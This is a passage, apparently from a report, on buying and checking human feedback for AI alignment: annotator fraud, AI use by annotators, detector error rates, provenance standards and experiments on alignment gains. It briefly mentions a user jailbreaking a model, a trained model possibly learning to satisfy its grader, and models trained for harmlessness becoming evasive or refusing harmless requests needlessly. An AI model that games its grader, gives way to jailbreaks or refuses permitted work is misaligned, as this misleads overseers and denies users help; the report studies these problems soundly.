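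Someone who rents an account may be good at the job. If the task is to solve equations, the developer may get correct answers without knowing who gave them. But if a Kenyan rents a Spaniard's account and answers questions about how to comfort the bereaved, a developer paying for Spanish people's views will record the Kenyan's views as Spanish, and no test of accuracy will reveal the mistake.

Fraud can also start inside the vendor. CzechCrunch's *Pád nejmladších self-made miliardářů světa?*, a Czech article based on reporting by Forbes, says that a Mercor employee who managed the relationship with Anthropic listed his brother and father as experts and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Months later, someone noticed that contractors had received more than Anthropic had paid for their work. Mercor says it recovered the money and that clients suffered no harm, but Forbes's sources say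 Anthropic did not know about the payments for a long time.

Former employees also told Forbes that North Korean operatives used stolen identities to work on projects for Anthropic and other American laboratories. Kurir's *Skandal u srcu AI revolucije*, a Serbian article on similar claims, describes several people working together on a video call to pass as one candidate. It reports that Mercor then brought in specialist identity-checking firms, which greatly reduced suspicious applications but did not end them. The claims about North Korea rest on former employees' accounts, and neither article gives the number of impostors. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* notes that the later breach at Mercor may have made impersonation easier.

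These cases suggest two inexpensive checks. An auditor can compare what the vendor paid each annotator with what it billed, which is the comparison that revealed the payments to the employee's relatives. The developer can also make unannounced video calls to check the annotator's face against the identity document and ask about a recent judgment. For example, whoever wrote the turmeric rubric should be able to explain why the bleeding criterion is worth five points.

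On the earlier $1 million order, a 15-minute call with each of 40 annotators would cost about $1,670 at the effective price of $167 an hour, plus the caller's time. Monthly calls for six months would cost about $10,000, or 1% of the order. The vendor can record that the check took place and delete the passport scan, so that a breach would expose less personal data.

### How often annotators use language models

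A developer can buy AI feedback openly for a cent. If annotators secretly submit AI feedback as their own, the developer pays the human price for it and may also lose its means of checking the AI labels it bought on purpose. For example, if people would disagree with an AI judge on 20% of a sample, but 30% of the "human" labels in that sample secretly came from the same judge, the measured disagreement would fall to 14%, overstating how often the judge agrees with people.

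*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) is an early measurement of how often crowd workers hand their work to a chatbot. The researchers paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and on summaries by ChatGPT. The classifier labelled 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, depending on the level of certainty required. Because the sample was small, the true share could have been anywhere from 20% to 61%. The task was also tempting to hand over, since a chatbot can easily do what is laborious for a person.

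By 2025, how often workers appeared to use language models depended heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in July and August 2025. They suspected participants of using a model if they copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using one. On Prolific, 8% of 50 participants met at least one of these criteria, compared with 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

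Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who had used a model, and with only 50 people in their sample, the true rate on Prolific could have been anywhere from 2% to 19%. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, a larger study, supports their estimate. It examined the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted answers that they seemed not to have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this.

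The suspected cheats in that study outscored the other participants, by a wide margin on some measures. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected model users passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 91% of the rest. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people had a model write their open answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. A developer therefore can't tell from the quality of someone's work, including their answers to golden questions, whether they used a model.

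Both studies covered writing tasks. An annotator comparing two answers can copy them into a chatbot and click the one it picks. This leaves no written text to examine, and the annotator pastes nothing back, so Xu and Malkin's paste-based rules would miss it. Public measurements of how often this happens are hard to find, and the rates above may overstate or understate it.

Vendors also do not publish how often their own experts use models, although some experts clearly do. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for doing so. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI use. The dismissals include only people whom the agencies caught or thought they had caught.

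#### Why work logs are incomplete

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article based on interviews with more than 30 annotators, describes how one of them evaded Mercor's monitoring software, Insightful, which records activity on annotators' computers. She was a retail expert who had to write requests that a model would fail, and her time limit per task fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. She switched Insightful off, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make a request that they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

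Another annotator, afraid of losing his place for being slow, switched the software off while he read instructions and finished tasks. His log would look as normal as the first annotator's, but it would leave out his own work rather than a model's. The unrecorded time also makes tasks look quicker than they are, which could lead a manager to cut the time limit again.

Closer monitoring can intrude on annotators' privacy. Bianet reports that the claims Scale settled for $12.5 million included invasive screen monitoring. Recording typing and pasting only inside the developer's own work window would reveal less about annotators but also miss more.

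Making a chatbot harder to use may not help much. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. On Prolific, suspected AI use fell from 4 in 50 people to none when people were asked not to use it, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Asking costs nothing, so it is still worth doing. The Chinese article suggests that realistic time limits would help more with experts, because the retail expert turned to chatbots only after her time limit had shrunk.

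#### When a model is allowed to help

Banning annotators from using AI would rule out some of the best human feedback described so far, because the annotators for the Skywork reward model could consult other models. To save time, Liu and colleagues also ran models on batches of the more objective comparisons beforehand, so that annotators could just read the models' answers.

Calling feedback "human" when annotators used a model hides how much of it came from the model. A contract could let annotators use a model to look up facts but not to choose the better response, and require them to record each use. The developer should also measure how strongly a model's suggestions influence annotators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) offers a suitable design. It compares annotators who see no suggestions with others who see a model's suggested labels, either with a notice that they came from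 AI, without one, or already highlighted in the text. If the assisted groups' labels are closer to the model's suggestions than the unassisted group's are, the developer is buying feedback that comes partly from the model.

### What a detector's flag is worth

Suppose a developer runs a detector on 10,000 written items. It catches 90% of the AI-written items and wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. The share of its flags that are wrong depends on how common AI-written items are.

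| AI-written share | AI-written items flagged | Human items flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 11% |
| 8% | 720 | 460 | 39% |
| 3% | 270 | 485 | 64% |

If 3% of 10,000 items are AI-written, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the human-written items will flag 270 AI-written items and 485 human-written ones. Most of the people whose work it flags wrote it themselves, even though its error rates are no worse than when AI-written items are more common.

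If each item pays about $83, as in the earlier order, refusing to pay for flagged items in the last row would save about $22,000 on AI-written work but withhold about $40,000 from people who did their own work. Even in the first row, honest annotators would lose about $29,000.

A vendor's headline figure can hide this problem. Prolific says that 98.7% of the answers flagged by the AI detector it sells are AI-written, and that the detector wrongly flags 0.6% of human answers. Both figures can hold only if models wrote roughly 30% or more of the answers in its test. In a batch of 10,000 answers where models wrote 3%, the same detector would wrongly flag about 58 human answers. Even if it caught all 300 AI-written ones, 16% of its flags would be wrong. That is much better than the detector in the table, but far worse than the 1.3% implied by Prolific's headline figure.

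Detectors may be least accurate for the annotators a developer most wants to keep. Prolific warns researchers not to use its check on tasks that require outside research, because these tasks involve copying text and switching tabs, which will cause false flags. A pharmacist who looks up case reports on turmeric does both. Liu and colleagues got their best labels from people who checked facts this way, so a developer that penalised these behaviours would discourage annotators from checking facts.

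Relying on intuition to spot AI use is not much safer. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those, 44 had noticed AI use, most often from a machine-like style or unusual speed. Seventeen rejected the work and seven withheld pay, though only five had used an automated detector. Speed looks like an especially poor clue. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users took about 10 minutes and the others about 6. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that chatbots made people faster.

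A developer needs less certainty to leave an item out of training than to refuse to pay for it. It can drop all 755 flagged items in the last row, including 485 that are human work, and still pay everyone. It needs further evidence, such as typing records, to decide whether someone cheated. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only 9% of the items that both checks flagged would be human work. In practice, both checks may wrongly flag an annotator who drafts in a word processor and pastes the result, so annotators should have a chance to explain.

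A developer that pays for flagged work can still deter cheating. It can stop giving work to someone with a long record of flags and no good explanation, and it can withhold pay where the evidence is direct. For example, Xu and Malkin recorded one participant pasting in the words "Ask ChatGPT", which appear on a button in ChatGPT's interface, and then deleting them. It is also better to recover the cost through a refund from the vendor than by docking an annotator's pay. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says that customers get back twice the cost of a response if an AI agent turns up in their study.

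### Consent, edits and resale

An annotator's signature proves that they accepted the contract, but they may know little about what they agreed to. One woman in the Chinese article wrote rubrics for Mercor without learning whose model they would train or what the project was for. A vendor can list the uses of the work, such as training, testing, publication, resale and copying the annotator's voice, without naming its customer. If the annotator rented the account, someone else signed the contract and the annotator never agreed to its terms.

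Proving that nobody altered a record is easier. When the annotator submits an item, the work platform can compute a hash, a short code derived from the contents that changes if even one character does. The annotator or the vendor signs the hash with a digital key, and the developer keeps a copy. Legitimate changes should be saved as a new version, with the original kept. For example, researchers reversed a quarter of the labels in one dataset in the RLTHF experiments described earlier, and a later user would need to know which labels came from people.

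No document can prove that a vendor hasn't sold the same feedback to someone else. The developer can demand a financial penalty for resale and the right to inspect the vendor's sales records. It can also have the vendor plant a few harmless invented details in the developer's copy, such as the name of a drug that doesn't exist. If a competitor's model later recognises the name, that is good evidence of a leak, but a failure to recognise it doesn't rule one out, because the model may not have memorised the name.

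### What existing standards and laws certify

Several schemes deal with the origin or quality of data. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, publishes the Data Provenance Standards, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a format for signing media files. International standards bodies, the European Union, California and China have also produced rules.

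| Scheme | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Data Provenance Standards | A dataset's source, method of generation, consent documents and licence | Voluntary |
| C2PA | A signed history of a media file's origin and edits | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | How an organisation measures and manages data quality, including labelling | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
| EU training-data summary | A public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | Binding since August 2025 for new models; older ones have until August 2027 |
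| California's AB 2013 | A public summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system | Binding since January 2026 |
| China's GB/T 45674-2025 | Security rules for annotation platforms, instructions, staff and checking | Recommended national standard since November 2025 |

None of these requires a developer to show who made each human judgment it bought. The two disclosure laws require information only about whole datasets. The EU's template covers training after the initial stage, including alignment, but developers can usually describe private datasets in general terms. AB 2013, which xAI has challenged in court, requires developers to state whether they bought or licensed their data and what types of label it contains. A developer could truthfully state both without knowing whether any of the pharmacists who gave it feedback had a licence.

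China's standard deals most directly with annotation work. Binding Chinese rules from 2023 also require developers of public generative AI services to train annotators, give them clear instructions and check samples of their labels. These rules concern how an organisation runs the work, so a vendor could follow them and still have an annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answers.

C2PA comes closest to checking individual items because it works file by file. A vendor could in principle store each judgment in a supported file format and sign it. The signature would identify the signer and reveal later changes, but it would not verify a statement in the file that a person made the judgment.

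A developer that wants proof for each item therefore has to write it into the contract. For the turmeric rubric, a useful record would contain:

- a code number for the annotator, and the date when someone last checked their identity and licence
- the version of the instructions they followed
- the original rubric, the time they spent and any model they used
- every later edit and who made it
- a signed hash of all of this

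The vendor can keep the list that links annotators' code numbers to their names, and an outside auditor can check a random sample against it. The developer then gets evidence of where the feedback came from without collecting thousands of identity documents.

### What a ledger can prove

Some researchers want to replace trust in the vendor with a blockchain, a shared ledger copied across many computers so that no single party can quietly change it. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such system, which splits work into segments and assigns them to a mix of computer programs, language models and human experts. These auditors vote, and those with more at stake get more weight. The scheme is meant to make honest voting profitable and malicious voting costly. The ledger records the decisions, while most of the data is stored elsewhere.

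Huang and colleagues label TRUST version 0.1, and it is still a proposal. They designed it mainly to audit the reasoning of AI models, and data annotation is one of four suggested uses. They report 72.4% accuracy across several models and benchmarks, and a proof that the voting reaches correct results even if 30% of participants are hostile. Neither result shows whether a system can identify who wrote a rubric.

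Suppose the vendor enters the turmeric rubric in such a ledger. Years later, anyone could confirm that a particular account submitted exactly this text at a particular time. But the entry would look the same if the account's owner had rented it out or ChatGPT had written the text, because the ledger preserves claims whether or not they are true.

Having auditors vote on whether work is good doesn't establish that a person did it, because a model may have written a good rubric. Voting also works less well if the voters all consult the same source. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time, but if all five secretly submit answers from the same chatbot, and it is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

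A ledger also can't prove exclusivity, because copies of the rubric may exist outside it. A developer and a vendor can get much the same protection against later changes by exchanging signed hashes every day and each keeping a copy. A public ledger is more useful to an outsider who trusts neither company, such as a regulator or a later buyer of the dataset. That outsider would still need the identity checks and work logs to find out whether the entries were true when they were made.

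## Measuring whether the feedback improved alignment

Even if a licensed pharmacist wrote every rubric, a model trained on them may still give dangerous advice. To find out whether the feedback helped, a developer has to train copies of a model that differ only in the feedback they receive and compare how they behave.

### Four experiments a buyer can run

| Experiment | What changes | What stays the same | What a difference can show |
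|---|---|---|---|
| Train with and without the data | Whether training includes the new feedback | Starting model, method, amount of training | Whether the feedback adds anything to what the developer already had |
| Vary the amount | A random quarter, half or all of the feedback | Mix of subjects and annotators | Whether buying more is likely to help |
| Corrupt some labels | The share of labels that the developer reverses | Prompts, answers, number of labels | How much label accuracy matters, and so what checking is worth |
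| Replace the annotators | Who judges | Pairs of answers, instructions, and either the number of labels or the total cost | Whether one group is worth its price |

Testing a model before and after training is an unreliable way to measure the effect of the feedback, because almost any training changes a model's behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a Mistral model's answers became more toxic on average, and more variable, after training on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. A developer that buys 12,000 comparisons about drug interactions should therefore train one copy of its model on them and a second copy, for just as long, on comparisons it already owned. The new data made the model safer only if the first copy is safer than the second.

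Two copies of a model trained on identical data also differ, because training involves random choices. If the share of harmful answers has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points across identical runs, two runs will typically differ by about 1 point by chance. Training five copies on each dataset and comparing the averages reduces this difference to about 0.4 points.

A developer that varies the amount of feedback has to choose the subsets at random. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that a small Llama model got steadily better at detecting toxic text as its training data grew from 25% to 50% to all of the human labels, which is a reason to buy more of them. But *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that a smaller, filtered dataset produced a better reward model than a larger, noisier one. If a developer trained on its best quarter first, it might conclude that more data does not help,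 when the actual problem was the lower quality of the data it added.

If a developer reverses 10% of the labels and sees no change, its test may be too crude to detect the damage. Before deciding to spend less on checking annotators, the developer can reverse half the labels at random, which should ruin the data. If the test still shows no change, it is too crude. Random reversals imitate the mistakes of tired annotators but not a shortcut that many annotators share, such as choosing the longer answer. To imitate that, the developer should also try changing labels to favour longer answers.

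When one group of annotators replaces another, comparing equal numbers of labels shows whose labels are better, while comparing the labels that the same budget buys shows which group is the better purchase. If 2,000 labels cost $100,000 from pharmacists and $10,000 from crowd workers, the second comparison is between 2,000 pharmacist labels and 20,000 crowd-worker labels.

### Why annotators' approval is a circular test

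Developers often ask people which of two models' answers they prefer. If those people resemble the annotators who supplied the training data, the test mostly measures whether the model learned what the annotators liked. In the turmeric example, four of the five annotators preferred the dangerous answer. A model trained on such choices would give dangerous answers more often, yet a new group of similar people might prefer those answers about 80% of the time.

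User approval has the same weakness. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user responded positively after jailbreaking a model (tricking it into giving an answer it should have refused).

A developer can avoid the circle by measuring outcomes that do not depend on whether people like the answer:

- **Factual accuracy:** how often the model is right, wrong or admits that it doesn't know, on questions with checked answers.
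- **Harmful compliance:** how often it gives usable help with dangerous requests.
- **Needless refusal:** how often it turns away harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how much warfarin would poison a dog that has just eaten some.
- **Unseen tasks:** whether a model trained on honest answers about drugs is also more honest about, for example, legal deadlines.

An evaluation should measure both harmful compliance and needless refusal, because a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on harmful compliance alone. It should also test each request several times. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* includes a case in which two answers from the same model to the same prompt differed in safety. If a model responds harmfully to a request 20% of the time, a single attempt will miss the problem 80% of the time, and five attempts will miss it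 33% of the time.

Some of these outcomes need an expert to define a good answer, and that expert should not have written the training data. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trains models with its own rubric but tests them on separate rubrics that people wrote for two medical benchmarks. GPT-4.1 grades the answers only by checking them against those rubrics. In OpenAI's validation, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did on five of seven themes. For other subjects, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) lists PRBench, which draws on 182 legal and financial professionals, and ProfBench, whose 38 experts were not allowed to use language models.

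### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

OpenAI and Anthropic published the best-known early experiments in 2022. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They also rated InstructGPT better at following stated constraints and acting as a customer assistant.

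Those results are approval ratings, and some of the judges had also produced the training data. OpenAI partly addressed this circularity by adding judges who had produced none. The new judges' preferences were similar to those of the original group, so the model had not just learned the tastes of particular individuals. But the new judges came from the same vendors, and OpenAI acknowledged that its annotators did not represent everyone who would use the model.

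OpenAI's other tests gave mixed results. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It also wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but not otherwise. It was not clearly better on tests of social bias, and it initially did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI reversed most of that decline by mixing some of the original next-word training back in.

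Anthropic took the opposite approach and let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. It selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. It hoped that a large, varied dataset would give about the same return on investment as a smaller one with more checking. Testing this would require the equal-cost comparison described above.

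Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistants. The larger models held steady or improved on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, while the small ones got worse. Anthropic found that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted, and that a model trained heavily for harmlessness tended to become evasive, which a buyer would have missed by measuring only harmful answers.

### What label errors do to a trained model

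*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports the corrupted-label experiment. The researchers trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons and treated its choices as correct. A much smaller model, T5-Large, then wrote pairs of answers. The researchers labelled each pair with the reward model's choice, reversed some of the labels, and trained T5-Large on the labelled pairs with DPO. They measured how often its new answers scored higher than its answers from before this training.

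They repeated this for Reddit summaries and helpful conversation, with 5% to 50% of the labels wrong. Adding 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but it lost more often than it won when the labels were random.

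The damage from one wrong label, called L in the earlier budget, therefore depends on how many other labels are wrong. In a set of 12,000 comparisons, correcting 1,200 errors would gain less than 10 points if 30% of the labels were wrong, but two or three times as much if nearly half were. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that crowd workers mislabel 19% to 37% of comparisons in one benchmark, so many buyers may be in the range where extra accuracy has a modest effect.

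Filtering out the least certain comparisons also improved the model when errors were concentrated among close calls, even though it removed more than half of the data. It did not help when errors were spread evenly at random. However, the researchers measured certainty with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and a real buyer doesn't have such a model.

The experiment has other limits as an estimate of what errors cost:

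- The reward model both supplied the right answers and judged the results, so its own biases could not show up as errors.
- T5-Large has 770 million parameters, far fewer than any leading model.
- All the errors were simulated, and none imitated annotators who share a bad habit.
- Neither task measured honesty or harm.

### What NVIDIA's human comparisons added

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compare pairs of answers from 17 models. Scale AI and Translated again supplied the annotators. The answers were to general, science and coding questions, and to questions in 13 languages other than English. Annotators could check facts online but not use a language model. As with its written corrections, NVIDIA kept the three closest verdicts on each pair and discarded pairs on which even those differed widely,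 which left 40,476 comparisons.

NVIDIA used the data to train reward models, then used two of them to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It also trained another copy of Llama with its own earlier reward model. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model picks the better answer. The other columns show the trained Llama models' scores on three sets of user questions, judged by language models.

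| Reward model used to train Llama | Reward model's RM-Bench score | Arena Hard (500 prompts) | WildBench (1,024 prompts) | MT-Bench (80 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.4 | 52.5 | 8.29 |
| NVIDIA's earlier one | 70.7 | 80.7 | 58.9 | 9.04 |
| New, multilingual data | 82.4 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 8.81 |
| New, English data | 79.9 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 9.24 |

The newly bought English data accounts for at most 6.3 points of the improvement on Arena Hard. The model trained with it scored 24.6 points above the untrained Llama, but the one trained with the earlier reward model had already scored 18.3 above. Arena Hard's margins of error are about 2 points or less for the trained models. Each run also used the prompts from its own reward model's training data, so the reward model was not the only difference between the runs.

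The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest of the three trained assistants, so a developer can't judge a dataset by its reward model alone. Answer length also affected the accuracy of the two new reward models by different amounts. The English one picked the better answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the worse answer was longer. The multilingual one's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English data may therefore have taught Llama to write longer answers, which language-model judges often favour. If so, some of the gain on Arena Hard came from length.

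A fairer test compares reward models trained from the same Llama model on different datasets. It uses JudgeBench, which checks whether they can recognise correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The model trained on the new English data scored 73.7%, compared with 68.6% for the best older dataset. This is evidence that the new comparisons conveyed more about correctness. Adding the multilingual data, for a total of 40,476 comparisons, lowered the score to 68.9%.

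None of this shows that the trained Llama became safer or more honest. Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and did not report tests of honesty, harmful compliance or refusal for the trained assistants alongside these results. The English data produced the most popular assistant, but the reward model trained on it was worse at recognising safe answers than two others. It scored 90.4% on RM-Bench's safety questions, compared with 94.1% for the multilingual model and 93.8% for one trained on the older HelpSteer2 comparisons.

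### Training on physicians' rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians' rubrics make better training data than other kinds of feedback. They used 3,500 HealthBench questions to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and another 1,000 to test them. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. Each score is the share of available points a model earned on the physicians' rubrics for the test questions.

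| Feedback used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, as demonstrations | 20.4% |
| An overall mark from the grader | 23.9% |
| An overall mark, given a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

The model trained on physicians' rubrics scored 10.9 points higher than one trained on a simple overall mark, but no higher than one trained on rubrics that a model wrote after seeing a good answer. This is surprising because physicians from the same project wrote the test rubrics, which should have favoured the model trained on physicians' rubrics. The result suggests that a developer might pay physicians for good answers and let a model turn them into rubrics.

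The 1.1-point gap between those two kinds of rubric is too small to rank them. Models trained on what seems to be the same kind of machine-written rubrics scored 35.9% in one part of the study and 37.2% in another, so details of the training run may matter more than who wrote the rubrics. The 3.9-point gain from showing the rubric-writing model a reference answer is larger, but Gunjal and colleagues give no margin of error for any of these scores.

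The result also seems to conflict with *RubricBench*, where human-written rubrics raised the accuracy of model judges by more than 20 points. But *RubricBench* gave its models no reference answers and deliberately used hard pairs. Qwen2.5-7B is also weak enough to improve a lot by learning the basics, which most rubrics include. Skalnes and colleagues, who worked with a much stronger model, found that machine-written rubrics did little to raise its scores on physicians' criteria. A developer of a leading model should therefore be cautious about replacing physicians based on the Qwen result.

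GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the test, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that grader. Gunjal and colleagues also work for Scale AI, although finding that a model can match physicians does little to help the company's sales. A HealthBench total combines safety with completeness and clear writing, so a buyer who wants to know whether alignment improved would have to look separately at criteria such as sending emergencies to hospital or admitting uncertainty.

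### Changing who does the judging

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific to rate 1,761 answers to prompts about gender. They then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from different social groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

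Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points. All three differences were statistically significant, so a developer that changes its annotators can expect its model to change. The differences do not show that one group judges better, because GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberal or White participants.

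Other choices mattered more than the annotators' group:

| Training on toxicity ratings | Reduction in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 24.2 |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 |
| Majority rating for each answer | 15.8 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, because keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings, while keeping one per answer gives at most 1,761. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of answers, so the last row had very little data. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

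The training method had an even larger effect. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, by 2.0. A buyer that changed its vendor and its training method at the same time could easily credit the vendor with an improvement that came from the method.

*ModelCitizens* also compared groups of labellers, but for toxicity detectors rather than assistants. A Llama model did better when trained on labels from members of the group each text was about than when trained on outsiders' labels or on a majority vote of both. This is weaker evidence if group members also labelled the test, because a detector has an advantage on a test labelled by the same group as its training data.

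#### Experts against ordinary annotators

It is hard to find a direct test of whether feedback from experts makes an assistant safer or more honest than feedback from ordinary annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* comes closest. A reward model trained on 4,918 comparisons by annotators with science degrees scored 94.3% on RM-Bench's safety questions, compared with 93.5% for one trained on 18,638 comparisons by general annotators. The first model did about as well with roughly a quarter of the data, but the two groups judged different questions, and the scores are for reward models rather than assistants.

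A developer could run the missing experiment itself. Pharmacists and crowd workers would judge the same 2,000 pairs of answers about drug interactions. This would cost about $110,000 in total at the prices above. The developer would train several copies of a model on each set of labels. Pharmacists who took no part in the labelling would then write a test that counts dangerous advice, false certainty and needless refusals.

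### Choosing between two datasets

Suppose a developer bought two datasets last year for $500,000 each and can afford to renew only one. Dataset A contains general preference comparisons, and dataset B contains experts' corrections of harmful answers. The developer trained one copy of its model on its older data plus A, a second on the older data plus B, and a third on the older data alone. The table gives invented results for the first two copies relative to the third, with 95% ranges in brackets.

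| Measure | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on 1,000 ordinary prompts | 56% (53 to 59) | 50% (47 to 53) |
| Change in harmful answers to 2,000 dangerous requests, from 4.0% | +0.6 points (−0.7 to +1.9) | −1.5 points (−2.6 to −0.4) |
| Change in refusals of 2,000 harmless requests, from 3.0% | 0 points (−1.1 to +1.1) | +1.0 points (−0.1 to +2.1) |

If the developer bought the data to improve alignment, only B has evidence in its favour. A made the model more popular, but it could have either increased or reduced harmful answers.

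A developer that also cares about popularity has to put a value on each effect. Suppose its model has 100 million conversations a year, including 10,000 dangerous requests and 100,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous. With A, users prefer the new answer in 56% of conversations and the old one in 44%, a net gain in 12 million conversations. If each is worth 5 cents, the total gain is worth $600,000, with a range of $300,000 to $900,000.

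B prevents about 150 harmful answers a year, with a range of 40 to 260, and causes about 1,000 needless refusals. If a needless refusal costs $1, B is worth more than A when the average harmful answer does more than about $4,000 of damage. At the ends of B's range, the threshold is about $2,300 or $15,000. (Counting A's possible 60 extra harmful answers would lower the central figure to about $2,900.)

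Most people who get a harmful answer probably never act on it. But suppose one harmful answer in 1,000 leads to a death, and the developer values preventing a death at $10 million. Then the average damage per harmful answer is $10,000, and B is the better purchase on the central estimate. If the "harmful" answers are mostly rude jokes, A is better.

More testing could resolve some of the doubt inexpensively, since a model can do most of the grading. B's result depends on the difference between 80 harmful answers and 50, and testing 8,000 requests instead of 2,000 would halve the width of its range. The ranges also leave out random variation between training runs, so the developer should train several copies with each dataset before it spends another $500,000.

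### The missing price of alignment

No developer appears to have published how much alignment improved per dollar spent on human feedback, and OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA gave no such figure with the results above. OpenAI came closest when it reported that reinforcement learning for its largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. That figure includes neither what OpenAI paid annotators nor any measure of improvement in honesty or safety.

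Measuring improvement is difficult partly because developers are still unsure what the feedback does. Lambert writes that the biggest question about RLHF is what it adds to a model, and that this is "still hard to answer". In his account, training on preferences mostly changes a model's style and improves its abilities less. Research on how to pay annotators does not answer this question either. Liu and colleagues' model of bonuses and linear pay assumes that the developer already knows what better annotation is worth to it.

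A rough calculation for *HelpSteer3-Preference* shows how misleading a single cost figure could be. The English data contains 32,413 comparisons, each with at least three judgments. NVIDIA has not said what it paid, but at $5 per judgment the total would be at least $486,000. The gain on Arena Hard is 24.6 points compared with the untrained Llama, or about $20,000 per point, but 6.3 points compared with the earlier reward model, or about $77,000 per point. The cost per point nearly quadruples with the choice of baseline, and in both cases the points measure how well the model pleases a judge rather than how aligned it is.

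A useful cost-effectiveness figure would need a stated outcome, baseline, number of training runs and full cost, including checking and discarded data. In the example above, dataset B cut harmful answers by 1.5 points for $500,000, or about $333,000 per point. The uncertainty in that reduction alone means the cost could be anywhere from about $190,000 to $1.25 million per point.

Vendors' revenue can't show whether the feedback improved alignment. Wang and colleagues argue that human specialists' data must still be valuable, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep paying for it even though they have the strongest models. The companies' spending is reasonable evidence that they expect to benefit, but they may be paying for better code or spreadsheets, or buying because their competitors do.

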